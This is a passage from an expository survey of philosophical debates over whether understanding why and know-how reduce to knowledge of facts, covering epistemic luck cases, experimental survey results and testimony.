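Sliwa denies that father and child know the same things about the fire. She discusses Pritchard's faulty wiring, but the argument also works for batteries. Before the marshal spoke, the father knew many ways a house can catch fire, such as an owner burning it down for the insurance money, someone falling asleep while smoking, or a heater standing too close to the curtains. When he learns that the batteries caused the fire, he can rule all of these out. The daughter may have distinguished only between fires that people start on purpose and fires that just happen, and she may not have ruled out that a witch was responsible. From the same sentence, she may learn little more than that nobody set fire to the house deliberately. The father therefore knows more about why the house burned down, and in Sliwa's view this is why he understands it better.

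On this account, the daughter does understand a little. Sliwa argues that the less understanding we imagine a child to have, the less plausible it becomes that the child knows the cause. Suppose the daughter has no idea what a battery is and, for all she knows, it might be a kind of lightning. Then she does not understand why the house burned down, but she also does not really know that batteries were the cause. She knows only that the cause was something grown-ups call "batteries".

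Sliwa also appeals to how people talk. It sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug is effective but does not know why it is, which suggests that understanding requires knowledge. Yet it sounds fine to say that John knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, which seems to show that knowledge is not enough. Sliwa replies that "knows why" is ambiguous here. It may mean only that John knows that some sentence about the cause is true, as a child might after being told about "faulty wiring". She adds that it is natural to infer from the description of John that there is something about the fire he does not know.

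Riaz, who writes mainly about moral understanding, describes more precisely what the additional knowledge might be. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma mocks the talkative Miss Bates in front of others, and Mr Knightley explains to her why this was wrong. Miss Bates is poor and used to be better off, she has known Emma since infancy, and some of those present will follow Emma's example. Someone who knew only that the remark was wrong because it was cruel would have a less informative answer. An even fuller answer would include why these facts about Miss Bates make the remark wrong. Riaz holds that a person who fully understands has a kind of "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing the explanations of similar cases and why the differences between the cases matter. The father, for example, might know why 9-volt batteries burned down the house, why the slimmer AA batteries would not have done so,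 and which difference between them explains this.

Riaz thinks this also explains Grimm's car example. Grimm knows that the faulty switch caused the gauges to fail, while the mechanic also knows why a faulty switch has that effect. If so, grasping is just a way of knowing, and there is no need to posit a separate mental state.

But the daughter could memorise the additional facts too. She might learn to recite that AA batteries would not have started the fire, because their terminals are at opposite ends and metal is less likely to connect them. If someone asked her about a 9-volt battery in a pocket full of coins, she might still have no idea what to say. A reductionist could add the answer to the list of things she needs to know, but there would always be another case.

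Sliwa could reply that a child who merely recites these sentences knows only that they are true, and does not know the facts they express. This is plausible, but it raises the question of what knowing the facts requires. One obvious answer is the ability to use them, which is Ryle's point about the man who could recite the distance from Oxford to Henley. Reductionism would then survive, but only because knowing a fact would already involve some of the abilities Hills requires for understanding.

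### Palmira's regress

In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. According to Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Sliwa also revises the reductionist account of understanding why in that paper. On the revised account, a person needs enough knowledge about why something is so, and how much is enough depends on the context. Suppose two people learn that a friend died of a particular type of lung cancer. One is a doctor, who can rule out other types of lung cancer, and the other has no medical training. In an ordinary conversation, the second person may know enough to count as understanding why the friend died, but not in a discussion among doctors.

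Palmira argues that this account leads to an infinite regress:

- To understand why the house burned down, the father must know enough about why it did.
- He knows enough if he can recognise and rule out the possibilities that are relevant in his context, such as arson or a cigarette.
- He cannot do this by sheer luck, so he must know enough about the context to tell which possibilities are relevant.
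- But knowing enough about the context also consists in ruling out the relevant possibilities, and which ones are relevant depends on a further context.

He must therefore know enough about the further context too, and so on without end. Palmira concludes that the father would have to rule out infinitely many possibilities before he could understand anything.

The regress argument is weakest where it claims that the father must know about his context. Even if he does not know what the conversation requires, his experience of fires may lead him to think of arson and cigarettes rather than witches, which would not be luck. The context may also set only the standard that other people apply when they say he understands. He could know enough to meet that standard without knowing what it is, just as a person can be tall for a jockey without knowing how tall jockeys are. The regress argument therefore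 does not refute Sliwa's account as it stands. But if a skill rather than further knowledge leads the father to the right possibilities, a reductionist still has to explain why that skill is not part of his understanding.

Palmira also tries to explain away Sliwa's evidence from ordinary speech. According to Palmira, it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why a drug is effective but does not know why, because speakers wrongly presuppose that understanding and knowing are the same thing, since the two usually occur together. But "John knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why" sounds acceptable, which is puzzling because it seems to deny this presupposition. Ordinary speech seems to support the claim that understanding requires knowledge better than the claim that knowledge is enough for understanding.

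### Are the abilities just those that any knowledge requires?

In 2018 Emily Sullivan defended reductionism in a different way. Sliwa and Riaz look for facts that the daughter does not know. Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, and grants Hills's list of them for the sake of argument, but denies that this makes understanding a kind of know-how. She thinks philosophers have confused two senses of "ability".

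Sullivan starts from virtue epistemology, which treats knowledge as a success that comes from ability. Suppose two people correctly believe that a traffic light is red, one because she sees it and the other by guessing. Only the first knows that it is red, because only her belief comes from an ability to get such things right. Some of these abilities, such as eyesight and the comprehension of sentences, work automatically, while others involve judgement. A good detective can tell trustworthy informants from untrustworthy ones, a skill that may have taken years to learn. But the detective still uses this ability to learn facts, such as that a client's wife is having an affair.

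A potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel is different. Watching any number of instructional videos will not guarantee that a beginner can do it, partly because the hands need to learn what the clay feels like. The result of using this ability is a pot and not a true belief. Sullivan argues that all the abilities on Hills's list are like the detective's, or like eyesight, and none is like the potter's:

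- **Following and giving explanations** are matters of language. Anyone who knows that batteries caused the fire can already answer the question "Did matches cause it?", and answering "Why did it happen?" is not a different kind of task.
- **Drawing conclusions** is a matter of judgement, like the detective's assessment of an informant.
- **Dealing with similar cases** adds nothing new, because knowledge already requires a person to get things right when conditions are slightly different. If the father can conclude that 9-volt batteries in a cardboard box started the fire, he can also conclude that AA batteries would not have started it.

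Sullivan accepts that a physicist who explains a newly discovered behaviour of electrons has a more creative ability, but says this ability goes beyond understanding. A person can understand why positive and negative charges attract without being able to invent a theory of electrons.

Sullivan is right that we cannot infer that understanding is know-how merely because it involves abilities. By that reasoning, seeing that a light is red would also be know-how. But the contrast with pottery does not rule out that understanding is know-how, because much know-how does not involve handling physical objects. Ryle's examples included chess and mathematics, and Weatherson's version of the regress argument concerns skill in thinking. Doing mental arithmetic also takes know-how, and the result is often a true belief. If Hills's abilities resemble mental arithmetic, they could be both mental abilities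 and know-how.

The argument also does not fully defend reductionism. Sullivan recognises that her opponents could still argue that grasping is a different attitude from believing, or that what people grasp is not a proposition.

### The toy car

Xingming Hu argues in *Is knowledge of causes sufficient for understanding?* (2020) that knowing the cause of something already involves a rudimentary understanding of why it happened. Suppose a child pushes a toy car and says that it is moving because she pushed it, but she cannot say what would have happened if she had not pushed it. Hu thinks she does not know that the car is moving because she pushed it, since knowing this requires being able to answer at least a few what-if questions, which ask how the outcome would differ if some condition were changed. Many opponents of reductionism consider this kind of ability distinctive of understanding.

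Hu generalises the argument. To know that an animal is a zebra, a person must be able to rule out that it is a lion. Similarly, to know that the push caused the car to move, the child must be able to rule out some other causes, such as the name she gave her dog. If she can rule this out, she can also say that the car would still have moved if she had given the dog another name. Anyone who knows the cause of an event can therefore answer some what-if questions about it.

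This argument is persuasive but limited. If the daughter knows that the batteries caused the fire, and isn't just repeating words, she should be able to say that there would have been no fire if the box had been empty. Hu thus supports Sliwa's view that the daughter has some understanding, and makes it harder to sharply distinguish knowing a cause from understanding why. But Hu does not claim that knowing the cause is enough for a sophisticated understanding, so the argument leaves most of the difference between father and daughter unexplained.

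### Abilities used and abilities gained

Morita argues that Sullivan and Hu both confuse the abilities people use to gain knowledge with the abilities people gain when they understand. Suppose Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is shaped like a pyramid with a triangular base, and that this shape makes the molecule polar, meaning it has a slightly negative side and a slightly positive side. She has good reason to trust the book, because her teacher recommended it and it has many good reviews. She uses her ability to recognise a reliable source, and so comes to know that the shape causes the polarity.

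Alice then learns that a water molecule is bent. Someone who understood why ammonia is polar could infer that water is polar too. In both molecules, the central atom attracts electrons more strongly than the hydrogen atoms do, and the shape prevents these pulls from cancelling out. Alice may be unable to make this inference, however good she is at choosing textbooks. She could look up the answer in the same book, but she would be relying on that same ability again. In Morita's view, she knows why ammonia is polar only in the sense that she knows the cause, and she does not understand why it is polar.

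The same distinction applies to the fire. The daughter knows about the batteries because she can tell that her father is a reliable source. This does not enable her to work out what would have happened with AA batteries, or that tape might have prevented the fire. Sullivan says that anyone who can infer that the 9-volt batteries caused the fire can also answer the question about AA batteries. That may be true of the father, but the daughter relied on what he told her and never made the inference herself.

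This is an effective reply to Sullivan. She is right that both the father's and the daughter's knowledge depends on abilities, but the daughter's ability concerns whom to believe, while the abilities Hills describes concern batteries and fires. Even if both are abilities to form true beliefs, someone can have one without the other. Morita does not show that the father's abilities amount to know-how, but the argument that the daughter's knowledge is not enough for understanding does not depend on this.

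Morita disagrees with Hu and argues that the child's ability to answer simple what-if questions in the toy-car example comes from already understanding what a cause is, not from learning what made the car move. For example, Morita knows that a cat sitting on a keyboard did not cause a collision on the road outside a station. Morita can therefore say that the collision would have happened without the cat, despite not knowing what did cause it.

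In another example, a strange string of text appears on a computer screen, and either the cat or a broken keyboard could be responsible. If an expert says that the keyboard is broken, Morita can infer that the text would have appeared even if the cat had stayed away, but still does not understand how the broken keyboard produced it. These examples show that someone can answer a what-if question about an event without understanding the event. They do not refute Hu's claim, which Morita accepts, that anyone who knows the cause can answer some what-if questions.

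Morita concludes that only deeper what-if questions distinguish understanding from knowledge of the cause. For ammonia, one such question is whether the molecule would still be polar if it were flat, with the nitrogen atom at the centre of an equilateral triangle of hydrogen atoms. It would not, because the pulls would cancel out. Bob might be able to work this out when Alice cannot, even though they read the same book and have the same background knowledge.

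Another of Morita's examples is less convincing. Bob learns in a geology class that typhoons in the northern hemisphere rotate anticlockwise because of the Earth's rotation. Morita says that if Bob understands this, he should also be able to say what happens to water going down a bathtub drain, where the Earth's rotation has no noticeable effect. But Bob could understand typhoons well without realising that the effect matters only on a large scale. A reductionist could say that he only lacks one more piece of information. Morita admits that the standard is high, and that it is hard to say exactly which questions a person must be able to answer.

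Reductionists can similarly reply that Bob knows more about ammonia than Alice does. He knows, for example, that the pulls of the atoms cancel out in a flat, symmetrical molecule. But if they started with the same knowledge and read the same book, Bob must have worked this out himself. He may never have thought about flat ammonia until someone asked him. If he already knew the answer even so, then people know whatever they can readily work out, and how much they know depends partly on how well they can reason about the subject. If he did not already know it, his understanding went beyond his knowledge. Either way, Bob and Alice differ partly in ability.

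This also creates a difficulty for Morita. If Bob could work out more than Alice from the same book, he must have started with some ability that she lacked. Understanding, like knowledge, would then depend on abilities a person already has, as well as giving them new ones. Morita recognises this and leaves open what the earlier ability is. The reply to Sullivan does not depend on the answer, because Bob need not have been any better than Alice at judging textbooks.

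A reductionist can still accept that understanding requires an ability to reason about the subject. On the intellectualist view, know-how is itself knowledge of facts, so understanding may consist entirely in knowing facts even if Hills is right that it involves know-how. Sullivan wanted to defend reductionism without taking a position on the nature of know-how. Cases like Bob and Alice suggest that reductionists must take one, unless they can show that reasoning well about molecules is not a kind of know-how.

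### Bengson's single kind of understanding

Hills and her critics are concerned with understanding why, but people also understand how to do things. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) argues that philosophers have wrongly treated these as two unrelated states. One of his examples is the baseball pitcher Phil Niekro, who was known for the knuckleball, a pitch that flutters in the air. Niekro may have understood the pitch without being able to explain why it flutters, while a physicist may be able to explain the flutter without being able to throw, catch or hit the ball. Treating all understanding as having an explanation would exclude Niekro's understanding of the knuckleball, and treating it all as practical ability would exclude the physicist's.

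Bengson objects to the view that there are simply two kinds of understanding, as there are two different minerals called jade, because it would leave their similarities unexplained. Both kinds are lasting mental states that come in degrees, and both involve making sense of something in an organised way that goes beyond memorised facts or mindless routine. They can also combine, so a player who is also a coach may understand a sport better than an equally skilled player who knows nothing of the theory.

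Bengson proposes that all understanding consists in having a good enough conception of something, which he calls "noetic". A conception is a way of thinking of a thing, and it must meet five conditions to be noetic. It must be correct and complete, as in Bengson and Moffett's account of know-how. Complete here means that it includes all the features that are central in the context. It must also identify how these features are connected and be consistent with the person's other relevant conceptions, and the person must have mastered the concepts involved.

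Bengson illustrates these requirements with Bitzer, a schoolboy in Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* who defines a horse as a grass-eating quadruped with forty teeth, including twenty-four grinders, that sheds its hoofs in marshy countries. Even if every item is correct, Bitzer only lists them, without connecting the grinders with the diet of grass or the shedding of hoofs with the marshes. If he also thought that hoofs were permanent, he would be confused about horses despite knowing many facts about them. If he were unsure whether a horse born with three legs was still a quadruped, he would not have fully mastered the concept of a quadruped, which is part of his definition.

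The daughter's conception of the fire has similar faults. It contains the batteries and the fire but nothing that connects them, and it fits badly with her belief that the batteries around the house are harmless. The father's conception includes the terminals, the spark and the cardboard, and how each led to the next. Bengson suggests that having such a conception may be what gives people the abilities on Hills's list. Understanding would then normally come with these abilities but not consist in them. A reductionist could object that the connections between batteries, sparks and cardboard are just more facts. Bengson holds, however, that a person can know many facts and still have an impoverished conception, and that conceiving of something in a certain way differs from believing propositions about it.

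On this account, theoretical and practical understanding differ in what the conception is good for. The physicist's conception of the knuckleball is useful for answering questions about why it flutters, while Niekro's is useful for guiding his throw. Bengson describes someone skilled with a fretsaw, a fine-bladed saw, whose conception of how to use it includes connections between the steps, such as the need to follow a turn of the blade with several short pull strokes. The conception also covers variations, such as damp wood or a blade that needs sharpening. A novice may know how to use the saw but lack such a well-connected conception, and so lack skill.

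The proposal explains how an organised grasp of facts and an organised grasp of an activity could be the same kind of state. But practical conceptions raise some of the same problems as practical modes of presentation. Bengson allows that such a conception may be implicit, that a person may be able to express it only by saying "like this", and that mastering it may require certain abilities. If mastering a conception of a pitch requires being able to throw that pitch, the conception does not explain practical understanding independently of ability.

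Skilled batters are also a problem for the requirement that the conception be correct. Bengson notes that batters, like people who catch balls, are unaware of where they look. A batter can therefore have a false conception of how he bats and still seem to understand batting. Bengson could reply that the batter also has an implicit conception that is correct, or that where the eyes move is not a central feature of batting from the batter's point of view. The first reply attributes to the batter a conception that contradicts what he sincerely believes, and the second requires an independent way to decide which features are central.

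## Can someone know how, or understand why, by luck?

Philosophers also use cases of luck to test whether know-how and understanding why are kinds of propositional knowledge. If knowing how to change a light bulb consists in knowing a fact about a way to change it, as intellectualists hold, then luck that prevents someone from knowing the fact should also prevent them from knowing how. Stanley accepts this test for know-how. If understanding why a house burned down is just knowing enough about the cause, as reductionists hold, then luck should undermine that understanding and the knowledge of the cause to the same extent. Failing the test would be a serious problem for either view, although an intellectualist could follow Yuri Cath and treat know-how as an unusual kind of factual knowledge that is compatible with more luck.

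The test relies on examples like those Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and well supported, but hardly any philosopher thinks he knows it. Philosophers call this epistemic luck, meaning that the belief is true but could easily have been false.

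### Charlie and the light bulb

Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*, compare two examples whose inventors drew opposite conclusions. In the first, from Stanley and Williamson, Bob takes flying lessons in a simulator. His instructor is an impostor who means to give bad advice and has fitted the controls with a randomising device. By chance the device changes nothing, and the impostor is so incompetent that his advice is exactly what a real instructor would give. Bob passes the course. Stanley and Williamson say he still does not know how to fly, so luck undermines know-how just as it does knowledge of facts. Ted Poston disagrees, because Bob would fly a real plane as well as anyone from an ordinary flying school.

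Cath uses a similar story against intellectualism. Charlie knows almost nothing about light fixtures, so he looks up how to change a bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The book's disgruntled author has filled it with false instructions. In a single copy, however, a computer error at the printers has replaced the light bulb entry with random text that happens to give correct instructions. Charlie reads this copy and follows it perfectly. Cath thinks Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb. But Charlie does not know that the book's method is a way to change one, since his belief is as lucky as Smith's.

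Stanley replies that this argument proves too much. Suppose Charlie wants to know where to buy light bulbs and consults a guide to Syracuse's shops, whose author sends readers to car parks and private houses. But the same kind of printing error gives him correct directions to a shop that sells them. Stanley thinks anyone who says Charlie knows how to change a bulb in the first story should be just as willing to say he knows where to buy one in the second. But knowing where to buy a bulb is knowing a fact. Cath must deny this, accept that people can know facts by luck, or give up the claim that Charlie knows how.

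Stanley's reply weakens the evidence that Charlie has know-how, because people may simply be lenient about luck whenever a question word follows "knows". But it does not show that he lacks know-how.

### Luck that intervenes and luck in the surroundings

Carter and Pritchard try to avoid Stanley's reply by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Suppose an archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. This is intervening luck, because something comes between the archer's skill and the hit. Now suppose strong gusts are crossing the field, but the archer happens to shoot during a lull. This is environmental luck. The arrow could easily have missed, but it hits the target because the archer shot well.

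Beliefs can be lucky in the same two ways. A farmer mistakes a big hairy dog for a sheep, and is right that there is a sheep in the field only because a real one is hidden behind the dog. This is intervening luck. If she is looking at a real sheep, but most of the animals nearby are dogs that would have fooled her, the luck is environmental. Carter and Pritchard hold that she lacks knowledge in both cases, because a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

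They claim that know-how, by contrast, is compatible with environmental luck. In their version of Cath's story, Charlie's book is reliable, but every other guide on the shelf was a fake. They think he clearly knows how to change a bulb, and they argue that if he later found out about the fakes, he would not conclude that he had not known how. In Cath's original story, which involves intervening luck, they agree with Stanley that Charlie does not know how. He can change a bulb, but he has merely stumbled on the right information, and being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. They also doubt that Charlie would say he had known where the shop was if he had picked the only accurate guide to shops from a shelf of fakes. If they are right, Stanley's comparison between knowing how and knowing where fails.

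Imagining what Charlie would say later adds little, since we mostly just repeat the same judgement. Someone who learned that a book was a hoax, but that its page on light bulbs was correct, might well say, "So I did know how to do it." The argument also requires that environmental luck prevents knowledge of facts. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, point out that several philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, dispute this. If the farmer who sees a real sheep knows there is one in the field, then Charlie presumably also knows that the method in his reliable book works, and his case is not an example of know-how without factual knowledge.

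Pavese also objects that it sounds wrong to say that, thanks to the manual, Charlie knows how to change the bulb but does not know that he can do it by following the manual. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, suggest that this may sound odd because of the phrase "thanks to the manual". They find it acceptable to say that Charlie knows how to unscrew the bulb but does not know that his book's directions are true, because he took the book from a shelf of fakes.

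### Know-how and understanding as achievements

In *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*, Carter and Pritchard explain the supposed difference by treating know-how as an achievement, which they define as a success due to a person's own ability. The archer who shoots in a lull deserves credit for the hit, but the archer whose arrow the wind blows back does not, so achievements are compatible with environmental luck but not with intervening luck.

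They say the same about understanding why. Campbell comes home to find that his house has burned down, and asks someone in a fire officer's uniform what happened. Suppose this person is on the way to a fancy-dress party and makes up an answer, faulty wiring, which happens to be true. Campbell then neither knows the cause nor understands why the house burned down. But if he happens to ask the only real fire officer in a crowd of people in costume, and the officer tells him it was faulty wiring, Carter and Pritchard think he understands why the house burned down, even though he does not know that faulty wiring was the cause.

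Knowing a fact also doesn't have to be an achievement. A visitor who asks a local for directions learns the way, but the local deserves most of the credit. Similarly, if Campbell tells his young son about the faulty wiring, the son knows the cause but does not understand why the house burned down, like the girl who heard about the batteries.

The view works less well for know-how. Carter and Pritchard imagine that Charlie learns how to change a bulb from a good source and then tells his young son. They conclude that the son knows that this is the way to do it, and can do it, but does not know how to do it, because he has mostly just trusted his father. This is hard to accept, and it seems to conflict with their proposal that anyone who succeeds at a task because of their ability at that task knows how to do it. When the son changes a bulb, he succeeds because of his ability to change bulbs.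 So does Charlie in Cath's original story, since luck affected how he learned the method, not how he carries it out. Morita's distinction between the abilities people use to gain knowledge and the abilities they gain applies here too. If know-how requires only ability in performing the task, someone can have it despite intervening luck in the lesson, as Cath thought. If it also requires ability in learning the task, a great many people who were simply told how to do something do not know how to do it.

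### Lucky understanding: the Comanche and the chestnut

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding is not a kind of knowledge because it is compatible with luck. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2016) set out his reasoning in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*. Knowing a body of information requires knowing many truths, and knowing a truth requires a non-accidental connection between mind and world. On Kvanvig's account, understanding does not require this connection because it consists of true beliefs that fit together in the right way, wherever they came from.

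Kvanvig's main example is a reader who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche, a Native American people, came to dominate the southern plains. The reader learned this from an accurate history book, but most books on the subject were wrong, and the reader had no reason to prefer this one. Kvanvig concludes that the reader understands the history without knowing it. He says the same of Richard Foley's imagined Swampman, a person assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, who has a vast number of true beliefs. Foley thought Swampman would have a great deal of knowledge, but Kvanvig thinks he would have only understanding.

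Stephen Grimm replied in 2006 with a case about a single event. A blacksmith likes to put chestnuts on a hot anvil and swing his hammer so that it barely touches each one at the moment the heat makes it explode. One day he fails to heat the anvil, and the hammer really does shatter the chestnut. Becky is watching that day and concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but on any other day she would have reached the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered.

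Both philosophers could be right about their own examples. Kvanvig's reader has many connected beliefs about a subject, whereas Becky has one belief about one cause, so she may seem to understand little even without the luck. Grimm also accepts that some luck is harmless. In an example from John Hawthorne, each child in a group receives a book that names a different city as Austria's capital. Grimm agrees with Hawthorne that the child whose book names Vienna knows the capital, and thinks there are similar cases of understanding.

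### Surveys about understanding

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on what seems natural to say about their cases. Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested whether other people agree. In their first experiment, 154 adults read one of four versions of the chestnut story and rated, on a seven-point scale, either whether Becky knew why the chestnut exploded or whether she understood why. The researchers excluded another 133 people, nearly all for failing comprehension questions, but including those who failed did not change the pattern. When Becky happened to see the one chestnut that the hammer shattered, ratings were about as high as when nothing unusual was going on. They fell to about the middle of the scale when Becky was hallucinating and her hallucination happened to match what the blacksmith was doing. Ratings for knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any version, nor did they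 when 46 other people rated both.

Another 80 people read either about Swampman or about someone who had learned the same science in the normal way. They rated Swampman slightly lower, but again equally for knowledge and understanding. In the Comanche story, which 82 people read, choosing the one accurate book from the library had no detectable effect. In the last experiment, 98 people read either an ordinary version of the story or one in which the book's author had hallucinated its contents, which happened to be true. The hallucination lowered ratings of knowing why, understanding why and understanding the history, but had no significant effect on ratings of knowing the history. This was the only case in which luck affected knowledge and understanding differently, and the difference was the opposite of what Kvanvig's view predicts.

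These results count against Kvanvig's claim as a description of ordinary judgements. They support Grimm only in part, because participants thought Becky both knew and understood. The samples were small (about 20 people per group in the early experiments), and the main conclusion rests on a failure to find a difference.

### Surveys about know-how

Carter and colleagues also asked about know-how, and compared people with different amounts of philosophical training. They recruited non-philosophers through an online marketplace and philosophers through blogs, and analysed answers from 448 people. Each person read one of eight stories, which covered four situations, each with and without environmental luck. In the two situations about know-how, Charlie is in a library full of fake manuals, and a man asks the only real expert at a kite club how to build a kite. In the two about understanding,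 a woman asks the only real fire officer in a crowd why her house burned down, and a scientist picks the only working instrument on a table. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the character knew how or understood why, and whether the character knew the corresponding fact.

| Average agreement | No graduate degree in philosophy: without luck | No graduate degree in philosophy: with luck | Graduate degree in philosophy: without luck | Graduate degree in philosophy: with luck |
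|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how | 4.89 | 5.56 | 4.16 | 5.20 |
| Knows the fact (know-how stories) | 5.87 | 5.78 | 5.85 | 4.40 |
| Understands why | 5.60 | 5.58 | 5.24 | 5.35 |
| Knows the fact (understanding stories) | 5.88 | 5.67 | 5.49 | 4.73 |

Among people without a graduate degree in philosophy, luck raised ratings of know-how and made little difference to ratings of knowing the fact or understanding why. Luck therefore did not undermine any of the three, which fits what intellectualists and reductionists predict. When luck was involved, people with a graduate degree in philosophy were less willing to say that the person knew the fact, but no less willing to say that the person knew how or understood why. Carter and colleagues note that this pattern fits the achievement view. In the understanding stories, however, the two groups' reactions to luck did not differ significantly.

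Both groups gave higher ratings for know-how when there was luck than when there was none, although luck should not make anyone more likely to know how to do something. Carter and colleagues suggest that people who had just read about a reliable manual thought mainly of the facts in it, and rated know-how lower to mark the contrast. They propose testing this by asking each person only one of the two questions.

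By contrast, among the 24 people who read the understanding stories and rated their own expertise in epistemology as high, luck lowered agreement that the person understood why from 5.85 to 4.64, and agreement that the person knew the fact from 5.38 to 3.55. Carter and colleagues suggest that epistemologists have learned the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes. But if teaching explains this result, it may also explain why other trained people separate know-how from knowledge of facts, since philosophy courses often present know-how as a kind of ability. Carter and colleagues answer that such courses teach nothing about know-how and luck. They also call their analysis exploratory and say it needs replication.

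Pavese and colleagues doubt that Charlie's library is a good test, because most people think that he knows the fact as well. They used cases in which philosophers more widely agree that luck prevents knowledge. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague got a promotion. He wrongly believes that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. Both the promotion and the address are Susan's, so his message reaches the right person. In another, an employee who hates cruises hopes not to win one in a lottery, picks a number at random, and loses. In a third, a desert guide heads for a mirage and finds hidden water there. In a fourth, a spy relies on a clock that stopped at four the day before, and happens to send a signal at exactly four o'clock. They also asked whether the person acted intentionally, since many philosophers think that doing something intentionally requires knowing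 how to do it. Participants answered on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Story (number of participants) | Knows the fact: without luck / with luck | Knows how: without luck / with luck | Acted intentionally: without luck / with luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories (478) | 33 / −14 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Lottery (157) | 42 / 15 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Desert guide (159) | 9 / −26 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
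| Stopped clock (157) | 40 / −12 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
| Stopped clock, reworded (158) | 41 / −13 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

Luck lowered all three ratings in every story except the first version of the stopped clock, where it had no significant effect on know-how. Pavese and colleagues think that participants took the question to be whether the spy usually knows how to send a signal on time. When they asked specifically about that Tuesday and that device, luck lowered the know-how rating, though much less than it lowered the rating for knowing the time. They conclude that know-how requires at least some knowledge of facts, which is weaker than the claim that it consists in such knowledge. They also argue that people judge an action less intentional partly because the person acting lacks knowledge. A statistical analysis of four of the five studies fits this explanation, but each participant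 gave all three ratings together, so the analysis cannot show which judgement influenced which.

The choice of stories favours intellectualism. Alvin can obviously send emails, so whether he "knows how to email the person who got the promotion" depends on whether he has the right address. The desert guide needs to know where the water is. Both are pieces of information, and Ryle's followers could agree that luck prevents people from knowing them. The spy's ability to send a signal on time is closer to a skill, and luck affected know-how least in that story.

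### What the surveys can settle

Philosophers may assume that everyone shares their judgements, and surveys can show when this is false. Carter and Pritchard thought it clear that a person who asks the one real fire officer in a crowd does not know the cause of the fire, but most people without philosophical training say the person does. Surveys can also show which details affect answers, such as whether the luck breaks the connection between a belief and the fact that makes it true.

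It is harder to say whose answers should count when trained and untrained people disagree. Philosophers may notice details that others miss, or they may repeat what they have learned to say. Scientists can check an instrument against other instruments, but we can apparently check a judgement about Charlie only against other judgements of the same kind. Even complete agreement would not show that know-how consists in knowing facts, since two different states could be equally vulnerable to luck.

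The surveys also depended on English phrases that may each cover more than one state. A survey in Russian could use *umet'*, which applies only to practical know-how, to ask whether Charlie knows how to change a bulb. If luck made no difference to the answers, even in stories like Cath's original one, intellectualists could no longer rely on how English speakers judge Alvin and his email.

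## Can an explanation in words teach someone to do something?

In the stories about luck, Charlie learned from a book how to change a light bulb, but hardly anyone learns to ride a bicycle that way. Philosophers call it testimony when a person learns something because somebody said or wrote it, and some think the limits of testimony show that know-how is not knowledge of facts. Psychologists have studied how instructions turn into a skill, and whether people learn to operate a device better if they also know how it works.

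### Poston's argument from testimony

Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, argues that know-how is not a kind of factual knowledge because, unlike facts, it does not pass easily from one person to another through testimony. Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, quotes Poston's two contrasting inferences. In one, Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, so she comes to know it too. In the other, Bill knows how to ride a bike and tells Hannah how, so she comes to know how to ride one. If Hannah understands Bill and is entitled to trust him, the inference about Obama is fine, but the one about the bike still seems bad. Both use the word "how", but knowing how a president will govern is a case of knowing that, like knowing how a bicycle works.

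Carter and Pritchard give a similar example. David, an expert guitarist, describes to Roger the exact finger movements for a special riff. Roger now knows that this is the way to play the riff, but he has not practised the movements and can't play it.

Poston claims only that know-how is difficult to pass on, so a few cases in which people easily pass it on by telling would not refute the argument. Cath points out in *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How* that, likewise, a few hard cases do not show that know-how is difficult to pass on in general.

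### What Bill would have to know

In *Intellectualism and Testimony*, Cath denies that Bill has the knowledge Hannah needs, using Stanley's distinction between what a person could do after training and what they could do in their normal physical state. According to the intellectualist, Bill knows how to ride because he knows, of some way of riding, that he could ride that way in his normal physical state. Hannah would have to know the same thing about herself. But she has never trained, so she couldn't ride that way in her normal physical state. Since nobody can know something false, Bill doesn't know that she could, and has no such knowledge to pass on. He can truthfully tell her that she could ride that way after training, but what she learns from this isn't know-how.

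Cath compares this with a door that opens when someone enters the code 4359 and pulls the handle up. Hannah can already press keys and pull handles, so she could open the door that way even before Bill says anything. Bill can know this about her, and once he tells her, she knows how to open the door. The reply thus explains why telling works for the door but not for the bike, without appealing to practical modes of presentation.

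However, the reply gives knowledge of the fact little role in producing the ability. Glick's swimmer with memory loss knew the corresponding fact about herself and would still have drowned. Similarly, after weeks of falling off a bicycle, Hannah would be able to ride in her normal physical state, but by then she would hardly need Bill to tell her so. A follower of Ryle can say that the training gave her the know-how and that the fact about her merely became true in the process. Cath shows that intellectualists can accept Poston's examples, which is all the reply needs to do, but does not show that knowing the fact helps anyone to ride.

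Another reply is that some knowledge of facts cannot be passed on by telling either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who saw Mark murder Tina. The witness knows a fact, but a person who only hears about the murder from the prosecutor does not acquire the witness's visual knowledge of it, which is more useful for convicting Mark. Know-how might likewise be knowledge of a fact in a form that only practice can provide.

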